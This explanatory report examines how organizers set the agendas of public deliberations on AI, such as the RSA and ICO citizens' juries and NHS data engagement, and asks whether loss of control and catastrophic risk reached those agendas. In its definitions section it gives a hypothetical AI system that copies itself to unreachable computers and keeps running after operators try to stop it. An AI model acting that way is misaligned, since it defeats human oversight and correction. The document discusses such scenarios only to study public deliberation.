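# Catastrophic risk and present harms on the agenda of public deliberations about AI

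## What is a public deliberation on AI, and who sets its agenda?

A deliberative exercise is any process in which members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it with one another and then give a considered view. Since the late 2010s, public bodies, research institutes and a few AI companies have run such exercises on artificial intelligence to find out where people would accept it, what they would forbid and which dangers worry them. Participants rarely know much about the subject when they arrive, and other people have usually already chosen the question, the speakers and the timetable. Those choices largely determine the agenda, meaning the questions, risks and options that participants can in practice discuss and make recommendations on. Organizers can formally allow a topic but still give it no speaker and no time, which in practice keeps it off the agenda.

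### The types of exercise

The citizens' jury takes its name and some of its procedure from the courtroom. Organizers select a small group at random, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the local population, and pay the members for their time. Jurors hear and cross-examine expert witnesses, discuss the issue with the help of facilitators, and make recommendations. *Citizens Juries* (2019), the Local Government Association's guide for councils, describes juries of 12 to 24 members that meet for two to five days.

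A citizens' assembly goes through the same stages with 50 or more people and far more time. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered five issues, and its advice on abortion led the government to call a referendum. The name of an exercise doesn't reliably indicate its size, though. Citizens' juries had a poor reputation in Britain after the early 2000s, and Česnulaitytė suggests in *Models of representative deliberative processes* that this is one reason later British organizers ran exercises much like juries but called them assemblies.

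In a public dialogue, recruited members of the public discuss a technology with scientists, officials and interest groups in facilitated workshops, usually to inform a policy that a public body has yet to settle. *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, from the British government's Sciencewise programme, says a dialogue needs a "policy hook", a clear link to a decision that participants inform but do not make. Some dialogues are small, such as the one for *People's Vision for R&D* (2024), in which the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a British advocacy group, brought 33 people together online for ten hours over four sessions. They heard from specialists in the first two sessions and then wrote a set of principles for public involvement in research.

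James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to measure how opinion changes once people have had time to think. Pollsters survey a random sample and invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants receive balanced briefing papers, work out questions in moderated small groups and put them to competing experts and politicians. They then answer the original survey again. At a 2011 event in South Korea, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%, according to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling?* Fishkin's centre treats such shifts as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. That strong claim depends on the fairness of the briefing and the survey. Participants cannot correct either one because, as Česnulaitytė notes, the method leaves them no room to influence the process.

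Participants do much more of the drafting in an online statement-ranking exercise. In Polis, an open-source tool, they submit statements of under 140 characters, and the software shows these semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. Organizers write the first few, called seed statements, so that early arrivals have something to vote on. An algorithm groups people who vote alike, then identifies the statements on which all the groups agree and those that divide them. Organizers usually pass both lists to a further dialogue or to decision-makers. According to *Polis*, a description by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the tool, the number of participants has ranged from 40 to 40,000.

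Unlike all of these, an ordinary opinion poll records what perhaps a thousand people think today, in a few minutes, through answers that the pollster has written in advance. Respondents learn nothing in the process and cannot raise a matter that the questionnaire omits. But the poll gives percentages for a whole population, which a jury of 20 cannot do. According to Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' Jury*, it is sometimes useful to know how many people say yes or no, but more complicated questions involve too many factors for that. A deliberative poll combines a poll's questionnaire with something of a jury's discussion.

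The averages in the first four rows of the table come from Česnulaitytė, who analysed 289 exercises for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. All 289 were commissioned by a public authority, selected participants at random and included at least a day of face-to-face discussion, so the count leaves out many academic and online exercises. The jury figure includes the larger panels usual in Canada and Australia, and the dialogue figure covers a broad class of exercises with 18 to 499 participants.

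| Exercise | Size | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 on average | 4.1 days | Recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 on average | 18.8 days, spread over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |
| Public dialogue | 148 on average | 2.1 days | Broad ideas and reactions |
| Deliberative poll | 226 on average | 1.6 days | Opinions before and after |
| Online statement ranking | 40 to 40,000 | Minutes each, over days or weeks | Statements that unite or divide the groups |
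| Opinion poll | Often about 1,000 | Minutes | Percentages for fixed answers |

Time is short in all the cases in the table. The OECD advises at least four full days for informed recommendations, but Chwalisz reports in the same survey that the OECD's cases averaged 3.7. A group that has to learn what an AI system is and then judge it in that time will cover a handful of topics at most, so somebody has to choose them.

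### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that AI systems already in use cause or plainly threaten to cause, such as discrimination, privacy loss, job loss and misinformation. For example, a scoring tool might mark down rental applicants from one ethnic group because past landlords did the same.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or irreversible loss of human control. For example, researchers discuss a small group using an AI model to design and release a pathogen that kills millions. The most extreme case is human extinction, which might happen if AI systems that run most industry and weaponry pursue a goal that makes the planet uninhabitable for people.

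Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems. One example is a system that copies itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keeps running after they try to stop it. If the operators regain control within a day, the episode is serious but not catastrophic. People often use the phrase more loosely, to mean losing control of their personal data or being subject to a decision that no human will explain, so a participant who worries about "losing control" may have either kind of danger in mind.

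Researchers disagree about whether present harms or catastrophic risks should come first, and statements in 2023 that warned of extinction made the disagreement familiar outside the field. Ethics-minded researchers, who prioritize present harms, point out that these harms have identifiable victims, often people with little power, and that regulators can measure them and act on them now. They also fear that talk of distant disasters draws money and attention away from what companies are already doing. Safety-minded researchers, who prioritize catastrophic risk, argue that extinction would affect everyone and could not be undone, so even a modest probability of it deserves a great deal of effort. They add that precautions that take years to build have to begin before the damage does. Many people hold both concerns, and much of the dispute is about how likely the worst outcomes are, how far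 to trust evidence about systems that do not yet exist, and whether work on one problem takes resources from the other.

### Who holds the agenda

The commissioner of a public deliberation orders it and is supposed to act on the result, the sponsor pays for it, and the convenor designs and runs it. One organisation may fill all three roles, or different organisations may fill them. According to a civil service blog post, Government Science and Engineering's *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (2026), Sciencewise offered projects up to 50% matched funding, which would make it a part-sponsor of a dialogue that another department commissions.

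The OECD wants a co-ordinating team at arm's length from the commissioner, but in practice the separation is often less clear. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) describes how abortion reached the Irish assembly's agenda because an independent member of parliament made it a condition for supporting a minority government. Ireland's prime minister also appoints the chair and secretary of assemblies that the government itself commissions. Civil servants replied in interviews that the state already trusts them to run core public institutions. The German-speaking region of Belgium divides power more than most places do, with a standing citizens' council that chooses topics for separate citizens' panels. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, an interview study of that model, found considerable room for capture by elites, but also that the separation of powers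 significantly reduced the threat.

*Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (Pfeffer, 2024) defines agenda-setting as drawing the boundaries and guidelines for the discussion, including the general issue, its framing, and the sub-themes that participants do or do not take up. Six things set the agenda over the course of a deliberation: who pays for it, the question participants are asked, the evidence and speakers they hear, the statements or topics they are offered, what moderators and facilitators set aside, and what the final report keeps. For example, a city council might want an AI system to rank applicants for social housing, and commission a jury of 20 residents to spend three days on the plan.

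A sponsor can shape an exercise by funding one topic and not another. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* recommend that organizers publish the source of funding and keep the design free of external interference. Suppose that a foundation concerned with digital rights pays half the cost of the housing jury, and its grant letter asks for a full day on discrimination. No one has told the jurors what to think, but a third of their time is now committed to the foundation's topic. A foundation worried about catastrophic risk could fund a day in the same way. To judge a grant's effect on the agenda, outsiders need to see the timetable as well as the source of funding.

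The question put to participants affects what counts as relevant more than any other choice does. "How can the council use AI fairly in housing?" assumes that the council will use AI, whereas a jury asked "Should the council use AI to allocate homes, and on what conditions?" can say no. If the question were "What should the council do about AI?", job losses and human extinction would both be relevant. Sciencewise prefers to start with a broad question where that suits the subject, for example by asking how to meet future energy needs before asking whether to build nuclear power stations. Pfeffer interviewed 14 people with experience of climate assemblies and found that those who want quick policy impact favour narrow agendas, while those who want citizens to challenge established practice favour open ones. Earlier work that he reviews found that open agendas also lead to vaguer results. If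 a jury on housing never mentions extinction, its agenda has therefore not necessarily been distorted.

Who writes the question also matters. Involve, a British charity for public participation, lists top-down framing as a weakness of citizens' juries. Guidance from KNOCA (2022), a European network on climate assemblies, describes three ways to choose a remit: through the commissioner, stakeholders or citizens.

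Organizers then choose the evidence and speakers, and they have had little to guide them. Roberts et al. (2020), in *Experts and evidence*, studied three Scottish juries on onshore wind farms and pointed to open problems in how organizers find and choose witnesses, what role a witness should play and what form the evidence should take. Saintraint reports that some critics of the Irish assemblies think chairs shape the outcome through their choice of experts. The OECD guidelines call for a range of viewpoints, a named curator who declares any conflict of interest, and a right for members to request more information. The housing jury might hear from the software vendor, a tenants' group and a data protection lawyer, but from nobody who can explain what happens when officials stop checking the system's decisions. Jurors could fill that gap if they noticed it and were allowed to call a witness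 of their own.

Convenors show participants what sort of contribution they expect through the topics or statements they offer. These are the session headings or menu of options in a jury, the questionnaire in a deliberative poll, and the seed statements in Polis. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a practitioner's field notes, recommends leaving deliberate gaps in the seed set that participants will want to fill. Suppose the invented council runs an online round before its jury meets, with seven seed statements on bias, two on privacy and one on cost. A resident can still add a statement about a system that no official can overrule. But the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, a guide for organizers, reports that participants cast 20 to 60 votes each on average, while a conversation among thousands may hold 1,000 statements or more. Most people will see only a small fraction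 of the statements, and fewer voters remain to see one that is added late.

What moderators and facilitators set aside is harder to trace. Polis by default withholds every new statement until the organizer approves it, and participants never learn whether their statements were approved. The Polis guide sensibly advises organizers to reject spam, duplicates and statements that combine two ideas, but it also lists "irrelevant" as a reason for rejection, which takes much more judgement to apply. Organizers can publish the full data afterwards with the rejected statements marked. In-person meetings seldom produce such a record. If a juror discussing AI in housing asks whether systems like this might one day be impossible to switch off, the facilitator may write the question on a sheet headed "for later", and the sheet may be thrown away on the last evening.

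A topic that survives every earlier stage can still be lost in the final report. The OECD guidelines recommend giving members the final say over the wording of their recommendations and letting them attach a minority report. Sciencewise also wants dialogue reports to explain divergent views and the reasons for them. In the invented city, 15 of the 20 jurors support the AI system with a right of appeal, and the other five want the council to refuse any system that it cannot shut down within a day. If the convenor's summary reduces both positions to a call for "appropriate human oversight", the council will not learn that a quarter of its jury wanted a shutdown requirement.

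## Which AI risks did citizens' juries and public dialogues discuss before 2023?

In the best-documented exercises held before 2023, participants mostly discussed whether a particular organisation should use AI for a particular decision, such as a hospital diagnosing strokes or a company shortlisting job applicants. They worried about error, bias, unemployment, unexplained decisions and the loss of human contact. The three exercises with the fullest public records were all British, and their organizers put neither loss of control nor extinction on the agenda. Jurors in one of the three asked about loss of control, but the conditions their jury produced do not mention it.

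### What organizers put on the programme

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, began a project on machine learning in November 2015. Machine learning systems find patterns in data and improve with practice instead of following a programmer's step-by-step instructions. The Society limited the project to uses that already existed or might arrive within five to ten years, and hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what the public thought.

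Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes two workshops held in March 2016, one in London and one in Birmingham, each lasting a Friday evening and all of Saturday. Recruiters sought technologically literate people for a shorter group in Oxford and people who relied heavily on public services for another in Huddersfield. Participants discussed health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art, with examples including cancer screening, robots that help to look after older people, driverless vehicles and computer-written poetry. The organizers chose not to cover robotics, employment or automated government decisions in detail, and the time limit left little room for dangers from systems not yet built.

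In 2018 the RSA, a British social reform society separate from the Royal Society, convened a citizens' jury with money from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It asked the jurors, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?", which left them free to reject the technology outright. Such systems make or inform decisions about people or businesses, with or without AI. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, between 25 and 29 people took part over four days from May to October and questioned 24 expert witnesses, whom the RSA chose with help from an advisory group. The case studies came from recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. The RSA also held two workshops for young men from ethnic minorities, because it thought that a jury resembling the whole population would drown out their experience. It says it picked the jury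 format to move from general talk about the ethics of AI towards practical conditions for use, a defensible choice that narrowed the agenda before the jury met.

In early 2019, two juries considered the narrowest of the three questions: "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, were then writing guidance on explaining AI decisions, and the ICO wanted the public's view for it.

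| Exercise | Remit | Participants and time | Topics supplied | Main conclusions | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos MORI for the Royal Society, 2016 | Benefits and risks of machine learning, now and over 5 to 10 years | Two groups for an evening and a day, two for one evening | Eight areas, from health to art | Support depends on purpose, beneficiaries and the cost of error | Not offered; absent from the concerns reported |
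| RSA with DeepMind, 2018 | When, if ever, to use automated decision systems | 25 to 29 people, four days | Recruitment, healthcare, criminal justice | Unbiased data, independent audit, a right to appeal, human oversight | Not offered; jurors raised loss of control |
| ICO juries, 2019 | Explanation against accuracy | 36 people in two juries, five days each | Stroke, kidney transplants, recruitment, offenders | The need for an explanation depends on the setting | Not offered; absent from the themes reported |

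Other projects of the period had different remits. The Montréal Declaration (2017–18) used public workshops to help draft ethical principles for AI as a whole. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council on facial recognition and similar technologies, so extinction would have been off topic. The same year Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen participation projects, held "We, the Internet", a dialogue that included a part on AI and reached beyond Europe and North America. Loss of control would have been on topic in Montréal and in "We, the Internet", but only a record of the discussions could establish whether any participant raised it.

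The table covers exercises whose organizers published long accounts in English of what participants heard and said. These exercises are not a random sample of those held in those years, so they cannot show how often convenors left out catastrophic risk. They are also no guide to practice in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

Their participants were not random samples either. Ipsos MORI's recruiters approached people in the street and filled quotas for age, ethnicity and social background. The RSA paid a market research company to recruit a mixed group, with roughly equal numbers who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. The organizers of the ICO juries advertised, mainly on a job website, and chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match the census. They also matched the jurors' opinions on automation to a survey of 2,074 adults that the RSA had commissioned. But people who answer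 an advertisement for five days of paid discussion may differ from other people in ways the census does not measure. Ipsos MORI warns that its workshops can show why people hold a view but not how many hold it, and the same caution applies to both sets of jurors.

### How jurors traded accuracy against explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the design and votes of the ICO juries. One jury of 18 sat in Manchester and another in Coventry. They saw the same materials, heard the same presentations and worked with the same two facilitators, so the organizers could compare the two groups' answers. Each juror received £500. Three overseers with no stake in the result checked the materials beforehand for bias towards either side.

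On the first two days a professor explained why accuracy and explanation might conflict, a lawyer covered data protection, and two more experts argued for one priority each. The jurors then spent two days on four scenarios. In each, an organisation could buy one of three imaginary systems:

- System A was 75% accurate, which is worse than a human expert. It was an expert system, a program that applies explicit rules, so anyone could trace its reasoning from start to end.
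- System B was 85% accurate, about as good as a human expert. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. People could learn which factors mattered to a decision but not how they mattered.
- System C was 95% accurate, which is better than a human expert. It used deep learning, in which a network with a very large number of adjustable values learns from examples, and it came with no explanation.

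In a thousand decisions, System A would make 250 mistakes and System C would make 50. The organizers chose these figures to give jurors a clear choice, regardless of what real systems could do at the time. For each scenario, jurors listed advantages and disadvantages in small groups, then voted anonymously and gave up to three reasons. The first three columns of figures are the votes for each system, and the last is the number of jurors, out of 36, who thought it at least fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

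| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two medical cases, most jurors wanted whatever worked best. They said that a faster, more accurate diagnosis saves lives and that stroke patients seldom ask how a doctor reached it. In the kidney case, a Coventry group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know they won but not the order in which the balls came up. A better match would also waste fewer organs. The few who preferred System B thought some explanation might help a patient avoid another stroke or improve their chance of getting a kidney.

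In the job case, jurors did not believe there was one best candidate, so they valued extra accuracy less. An unsuccessful applicant could use an explanation to improve, or to find out whether the system had favoured a certain sort of person. Jurors argued most passionately about the police case. Several doubted that software could judge whether someone would reoffend, and they wanted an explanation that an officer and an offender could talk through together. Some jurors, however, hoped that System C would remove the prejudices of individual officers. The two juries agreed closely except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B and the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems.

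Before selection, 23 of these 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. Since 31 jurors voted for System C in the stroke case, at least 18 of those 23 must have voted for it. Their general unease evidently mattered less once the organizers described a specific benefit, which is one reason to expect calmer conclusions from exercises built on scenarios than from those that ask about AI as a whole.

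By the last day, no juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every setting, and only one wanted an explanation where a human decision-maker would not normally give one. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a blanket legal right to an explanation might not match what citizens want, and that policymakers should set rules separately for each field. The results informed the guidance. HeRC, a health data research centre at the University of Manchester, says jurors met policymakers in May 2019 to discuss the findings. It dates the juries to February and March, while the other two accounts give only February.

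The design of the exercise may have affected the votes. The ICO's interim report, *Project explAIn* (2019), acknowledges that the choice between accuracy and explanations may have been a "false dichotomy", because developers can sometimes explain very accurate systems too. It adds that the organizers may have overstated the systems' accuracy and did not tell jurors how well each system would hold up when conditions changed. Jurors may therefore have trusted System C more than they would have trusted a real product. Industry representatives who discussed the results in March 2019 asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined themselves as a misdiagnosed patient.

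Van der Veer and colleagues identify another weakness. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from someone who supported stroke patients, while in the other scenarios they heard from recruiters and criminal justice specialists, who would use the system rather than be subject to its decisions. Some of the gap between the medical and non-medical votes surely reflects a real difference between a stroke and a job application, but some may come from who was speaking.

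The omission of robustness matters most here. The jurors considered opaque systems one decision at a time, with an error rate the organizers had fixed in advance and each mistake affecting one person. Nobody asked them what should happen if a system that no one could explain began to behave differently in use than it had in testing, or if every hospital came to depend on the same system. One Coventry juror came close to the subject, writing that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that was almost always right. Another group asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. The 31 votes for System C are therefore good evidence that people will accept a black box for a stroke scan on favourable terms, but they don't show how much opacity people would accept in systems with wider powers.

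### What worried participants

The Royal Society's dialogue had a broader remit, so participants could discuss a wider range of risks. Ipsos MORI sorted their worries into four groups: the technology could harm people, replace them, depersonalise them or restrict them.

Participants mostly understood harm as accidents and mistakes. They wanted engineers to test driverless cars on icy roads, in heavy rain and with objects suddenly appearing in front of them, and they wanted an experienced consultant to check a machine's diagnosis. Hardly anyone minded a poor film recommendation, because little depended on it. Some pointed out that a system that learns must make mistakes along the way, and one Londoner said she had no faith in more ambitious systems because of the autocorrect on her phone.

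Participants worried that AI would depersonalise things they valued in their own lives. Some thought that driverless cars would take away the pleasure of driving. A participant in Birmingham who had used poetry to tell strangers about losing a house could not accept a machine as a poet. Others expected to visit a room with a computer in it instead of a doctor. Participants also feared that AI would restrict people, because they doubted that software could understand an individual. They thought a system that generalised from other people's data might steer a child towards one occupation too early, or label someone depressed and so affect their career or driving licence.

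Participants repeatedly raised unemployment, although the organizers had not planned to cover it in detail. One Londoner thought a machine could do most parts of the job. Participants noted that earlier automation had mainly removed low-skilled work, whereas machine learning might reach every sector at once. They also worried that people would lose skills, such as map reading or a pharmacist's judgement, and about what would happen if the technology failed once everybody depended on it. The topic still reached the final report, in which Ipsos MORI made replacement one of its four categories.

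Participants in both exercises judged the institution using the software as much as the software itself. The RSA's jurors broadly supported AI in the National Health Service, which they trusted, and their main fear was that data collected for training might end up with insurers. They were much warier of police use of facial recognition. They were open to software that helped decide a pay rise, if employees knew about it and could see the criteria. The Royal Society's participants cared a great deal about the motives of whoever was behind an application, and many assumed that the underlying technology was neutral.

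Some of these suspicions involved very large-scale harm. In the RSA's jury, the list of disadvantages included corrupt governments using automated decisions to manipulate whole populations. A participant in the Royal Society's London workshop thought that the authorities would prefer an obedient robot to a disobedient person, and that machines would soon be sending away anyone who spoke out. These fears do not fit neatly under present harms, since no such regime was in prospect in Britain. They are not fears of losing control of AI either, since the London participant was afraid of machines that do exactly as their owners tell them.

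### Robots, films and the question of control

Science fiction came up in both of the broader exercises, in different ways. When Ipsos MORI's facilitators introduced machine learning, many participants pictured robots that learn as a person does. Several found the idea absurd, and one in Birmingham insisted that a computer could never learn to make its own decisions or rival a brain. After more discussion, most participants agreed that machine learning was different from human learning and from artificial intelligence. The distinction was useful for discussing fraud detection or online adverts, but it also let people treat more capable machines as a separate subject.

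An Oxford participant said that machines were "taking over", but meant taking over jobs, and gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example. Ipsos MORI's account of participants' concerns contains no discussion of machines seizing power or wiping out humanity. This does not prove that nobody raised the subject, because the company reported views by the strength of feeling behind them and did not count speakers. A single remark about killer robots that nobody took up could easily have been left out of the analysis.

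The RSA kept a better record, because it printed the technical questions that jurors put to its experts. Six of the 13 questions concern control or more powerful AI. Jurors asked how people keep control of systems that nobody has programmed in the usual way, and whether someone could stop a system from learning at a certain point to keep control. They asked what happens if it learns something its makers did not intend, and what could prevent AI from turning malicious or being used maliciously. After a Royal Society adviser said that AI was expert at one thing at a time, one juror asked whether it was likely to become more general. Another asked how far developers would go and whether it would be "Terminator-style", after the films in which a military computer network turns on humanity.

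These jurors raised loss of control themselves, after a lesson on what machine learning is. Apart from the Terminator remark, their questions were serious. One was what happens when a system learns something unintended, which is close to a central problem for AI safety researchers. Others, such as how to stop hackers or whether the data represents a whole community, concerned familiar present harms. The jurors put both kinds of question to the experts and showed no sign of seeing them as competing.

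The experts and organizers answered mainly with reassurance. The adviser's briefing had told jurors that systems with the full range of human abilities were at least decades away and might never be possible. In one session jurors tried out AutoDraw, a drawing tool that guesses what the user is sketching, the voice assistant Siri, and a *Harry Potter* chapter written with predictive text. The RSA had meant the session to show what AI could be used for, but found that it also eased some jurors' fear of general AI, because they saw how hard it was to get even one narrow application right. The RSA's summary says one benefit of the process was that it seemed to calm some of the "more alarmist concerns" while bringing out more nuanced ones about transparency, explanation and clarity.

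There is a case for that judgement. The jury was asked about systems already in use, and a juror who believes that recruitment tools might turn into the Terminator will not give useful advice on them. The RSA also summarised each session and had jurors agree the summary at the next one, so they could object. Some may have found the answers convincing.

But the reassurance rested on thin evidence, because the clumsy predictive text of 2018 was a poor guide to what later systems would do. Within five years, companies were offering general-purpose chatbots that could write essays and computer code. People still dispute whether these match the full range of human abilities, but the juror who asked if AI would become more general had asked a good question. The RSA's label "alarmist" could cover both a joke about a film and a serious question about how to stop a system that has learned the wrong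 thing.

The RSA's report says that some jurors, especially older ones, found it hard to accept that machines no longer needed step-by-step programming, because they could not see how anyone would then keep control. The RSA treated this largely as a difficulty in understanding the technology. It turned the worry into more manageable questions about who controls the training data, who is accountable, how thoroughly an organisation tests a system before use and how it protects users' information from hackers. The report then lists 15 key questions for institutions to discuss in future, covering data sharing, hacking, regulation, profit and fairness. None is about how people would stop or correct a system that had gone wrong. The report's seven conditions for designing and using such systems do not cover this either, although jurors did want human oversight of significant decisions.

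The RSA's facilitators most likely steered participants away from both catastrophic risk and unemployment because they had a narrow question and four days to answer it. Anxiety about jobs, a present harm, ran through the whole jury, and the organizers report that some participants needed constant reassurance to keep them from straying from the question. Mentions of the Terminator met much the same response, so the RSA doesn't seem to have objected to catastrophic risk in particular.

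In the ICO's project, complaints about public misconceptions of AI came from industry. Some executives at its discussions saw wider education as a way to correct these misconceptions and what they considered a distorted portrayal in the media. Jurors also asked for more public education, and suggested that it could cover how the systems work, their benefits and common misconceptions. The ICO warned that a campaign stressing the benefits could make people less likely to question AI, and that one devoted to the dangers would be equally harmful. The jurors seem to have come away thinking about AI more broadly than the four scenarios required. The Manchester jury wrote in a statement to its neighbours that it now saw the importance of AI "for future generations, and for the world". The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit that helped to run the juries, published the statement but does not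 record what the jurors had in mind.

A later project, the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI, began in July 2022 and officially ended in March 2023. It brought people from marginalised communities into discussion with researchers and businesses. Manchester Metropolitan University lists building public trust in AI and repairing "negative perceptions created by the media" among the panel's purposes. The university does not name those perceptions, which may have been about job losses or surveillance as much as about killer robots. That aim gives facilitators a reason to reassure a frightened participant before finding out whether the fear is well founded.

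## Why do regulators, health services and city governments commission deliberations on privacy and bias?

So many public deliberations on AI may deal with privacy, bias and explanations of AI decisions because commissioners ask about decisions they can make themselves. A data protection regulator can tell companies their duties to the people whose records they process, but it has no say over whether an AI system escapes its developers' control. A health service can decide who sees patient records, and a city council can decide how its own staff use software. The best-documented cases mostly fit this explanation. It is harder to explain why a public body whose job includes catastrophic risk would not ask the public about it.

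### From a legal duty to a jury question

A public body commissions a deliberation when a job given to it by law or by a minister requires a decision that the law does not settle, such as how much a company must tell someone when software turns down their application. Officials and industry may agree on an answer, but the people it affects could still reject it, so the body looks for evidence that ordinary people who know the facts would find the decision acceptable. That evidence is of little use if officials drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, so they promise in advance to respond. Before promising, they check that they could act on whatever participants are likely to recommend, which removes most issues outside their powers from the question.

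International guidance encourages authorities to choose problems they can act on. In its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes*, the OECD (2022) advises involving citizens only when they can help solve a problem and the decision has not already been made. Senior leaders should be committed to using the results, and it should be "possible to act on the advice received from people". Officials facing a broad challenge should look for smaller problems within it. If participants raise other grievances, organizers can guide them towards "appropriate channels", but there is no obvious channel for worries about human extinction.

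The standard for juries and assemblies is stricter. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, Chwalisz wants the commissioner to commit publicly to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and then to report regularly on the ones it accepts. This protects participants, who give up several days and have good reason to resent an exercise that has no effect. But it also makes a broad question risky for the commissioner, because any recommendation it cannot carry out will look like a broken promise.

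This habit predates the OECD's principles. The OECD based them on existing practice and published them in 2020, a year after the ICO's juries on explaining AI decisions. Malcolm Oswald, one of the 14 practitioners who advised on them, came from the company that organised the ICO's juries. The OECD's count of exercises is slanted towards questions that officials can act on, because Chwalisz included only exercises in which decision-makers had agreed to respond or act.

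The 2022 guidelines do not require narrow questions, and also encourage authorities to let citizens identify the most pressing problems before any policy exists. A public body could follow that advice and ask about AI as a whole, provided its powers were equally wide or it was willing to pass the answers on to someone else.

### A regulator with guidance to write

The ICO's juries grew out of a review of the British AI industry that Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti conducted for the government. In October 2017 they recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. Six months later the government's AI Sector Deal gave the two bodies the task of writing "guidance to assist in explaining AI decisions". The question put to the juries was closely related to that task: whether AI decisions should be explained even if that makes the systems less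 accurate.

The legal background was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that the ICO enforced in Britain. The GDPR does not mention AI, but the ICO lists several provisions that bear on it. Articles 13 to 15 give people the right to know when an organisation makes a solely automated decision about them, and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects. If an organisation does make such a decision, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the law, adds that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision afterwards.

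These provisions don't specify how full an explanation has to be, or whether a hospital owes a patient the same explanation that an employer owes an applicant. The ICO could settle such points in guidance without waiting for Parliament. *The basics of explaining AI* describes the ICO's guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, so the regulator was free to decide its contents.

However, the ICO's powers would have allowed other questions. It could have asked jurors when people should be able to insist on a human decision. It could also have asked which uses of AI are too dangerous to allow, drawing on Article 35, which obliges organisations to assess in advance any processing likely to carry high risks for individuals. The ICO's powers limited what it could ask, and the task ministers had given it determined which questions it chose. The other commissioner, the patient safety centre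 in Manchester, had a similar influence. It was already studying what the public thought of AI in healthcare, and two of the four scenarios were medical.

Loss of control fell outside the ICO's remit on almost any reading, because the GDPR protects individuals whose personal data an organisation processes. If the jurors had spent a day on systems that copy themselves to other computers, the ICO could have done very little with their conclusions.

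### A health service that needs patients' records

A health service has an even more practical need for public support. Patients in England can opt out of some uses of their records, so if they distrust the service, researchers and planners lose data. In June 2022 the government published a strategy, Data Saves Lives, which promised large-scale public engagement on questions that were "high priority or particularly complex". NHS England, which runs the health service in England, explained how it would do this in *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* (2023). It allocated up to £2 million until March 2025 and hired a research company, Thinks Insight & Strategy, to do the work.

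The plan had three rounds, in each of which 120 people would deliberate for three days at four regional sites linked by video. Ten smaller workshops would reach people for whom the main event was unsuitable, and a survey of 1,000 people would test opinion more widely. The topics were issues the service had yet to settle: commercial use of NHS data, the rules for opting out, and the secure systems through which researchers use records. NHS England said the deliberations "will need to support development and delivery" of named programmes, including the Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by different parts of the service. This remit was much narrower than the general question of how the NHS should use AI.

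The agenda changed as official priorities changed. AI was planned for the last round, as one example of a novel use of data. Four rounds took place, and none had AI as its main subject. NHS England describes the second as dealing with a single patient record and the use of GP data beyond a patient's own care, neither of which was among the original themes. The third covered opt-outs. In the fourth, according to NHS England's *Cohort 4 national engagement on data*, participants considered when it is acceptable to link health data with other data, such as other government departments' records, for uses ranging from research to finding people who were no longer eligible for support.

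Commissioners are open about what they gain from deliberation. NHS England modelled its programme on OneLondon, an earlier deliberation about health data in the capital. In the foreword to OneLondon's *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data*, three senior officials called the result "a clear instruction from the public". A data controller can cite such an instruction to defend a decision to share records. The same officials would have had no use for a recommendation to slow down the development of advanced AI.

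The health service also has more to say about consent than the other commissioners, and the ICO's juries largely set the subject aside. The rules on opting out are up for reform, so participants who say that patients should be able to refuse one use of their data and allow another are advising on a decision that has yet to be made.

### Cities and their own data

Camden, a London borough, started from software its staff already used, an index of residents' records that helps them check applications for disabled parking badges, school places and council housing. In *Have your say on how Camden uses your data*, the council described the index and asked residents, "Is this a correct use of your data?" It also asked which principles a data charter should contain.

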